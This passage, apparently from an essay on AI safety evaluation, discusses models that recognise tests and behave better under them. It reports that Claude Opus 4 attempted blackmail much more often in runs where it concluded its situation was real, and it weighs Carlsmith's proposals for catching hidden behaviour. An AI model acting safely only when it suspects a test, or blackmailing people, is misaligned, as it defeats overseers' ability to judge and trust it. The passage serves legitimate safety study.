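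Suppose a model does something harmful in 40 per cent of the emergencies it believes are real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of all tests, it will fail 20 per cent of them. If a later version recognises 95 per cent, it will fail only 2 per cent. Its developers would see a tenfold improvement, but the model would be just as dangerous in a real emergency as before. If they then trained it on its test results, they would mainly be rewarding it for noticing tests.

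There is some evidence that a model acts differently when it believes a situation is real. When Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that it was real and 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The runs may have differed in other ways, so the model's stated conclusion may not have caused the difference. Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks an emergency is fictional may play the villain, even if it would never act that way in a real one.

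More realistic tests would help for a while. Carlsmith suggests that researchers might eventually make a model believe in an opportunity that doesn't exist by directly altering its internal picture of the world. They could also add random noise to its internal workings, which might disrupt an attempt to hide something. He doesn't think developers can count on either method. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that an AI that can be fooled this way differs from one that has found a real opportunity and understands it in detail. Researchers would need a theory of how the two are alike, and they could test it fully only by giving an AI the real opportunity.
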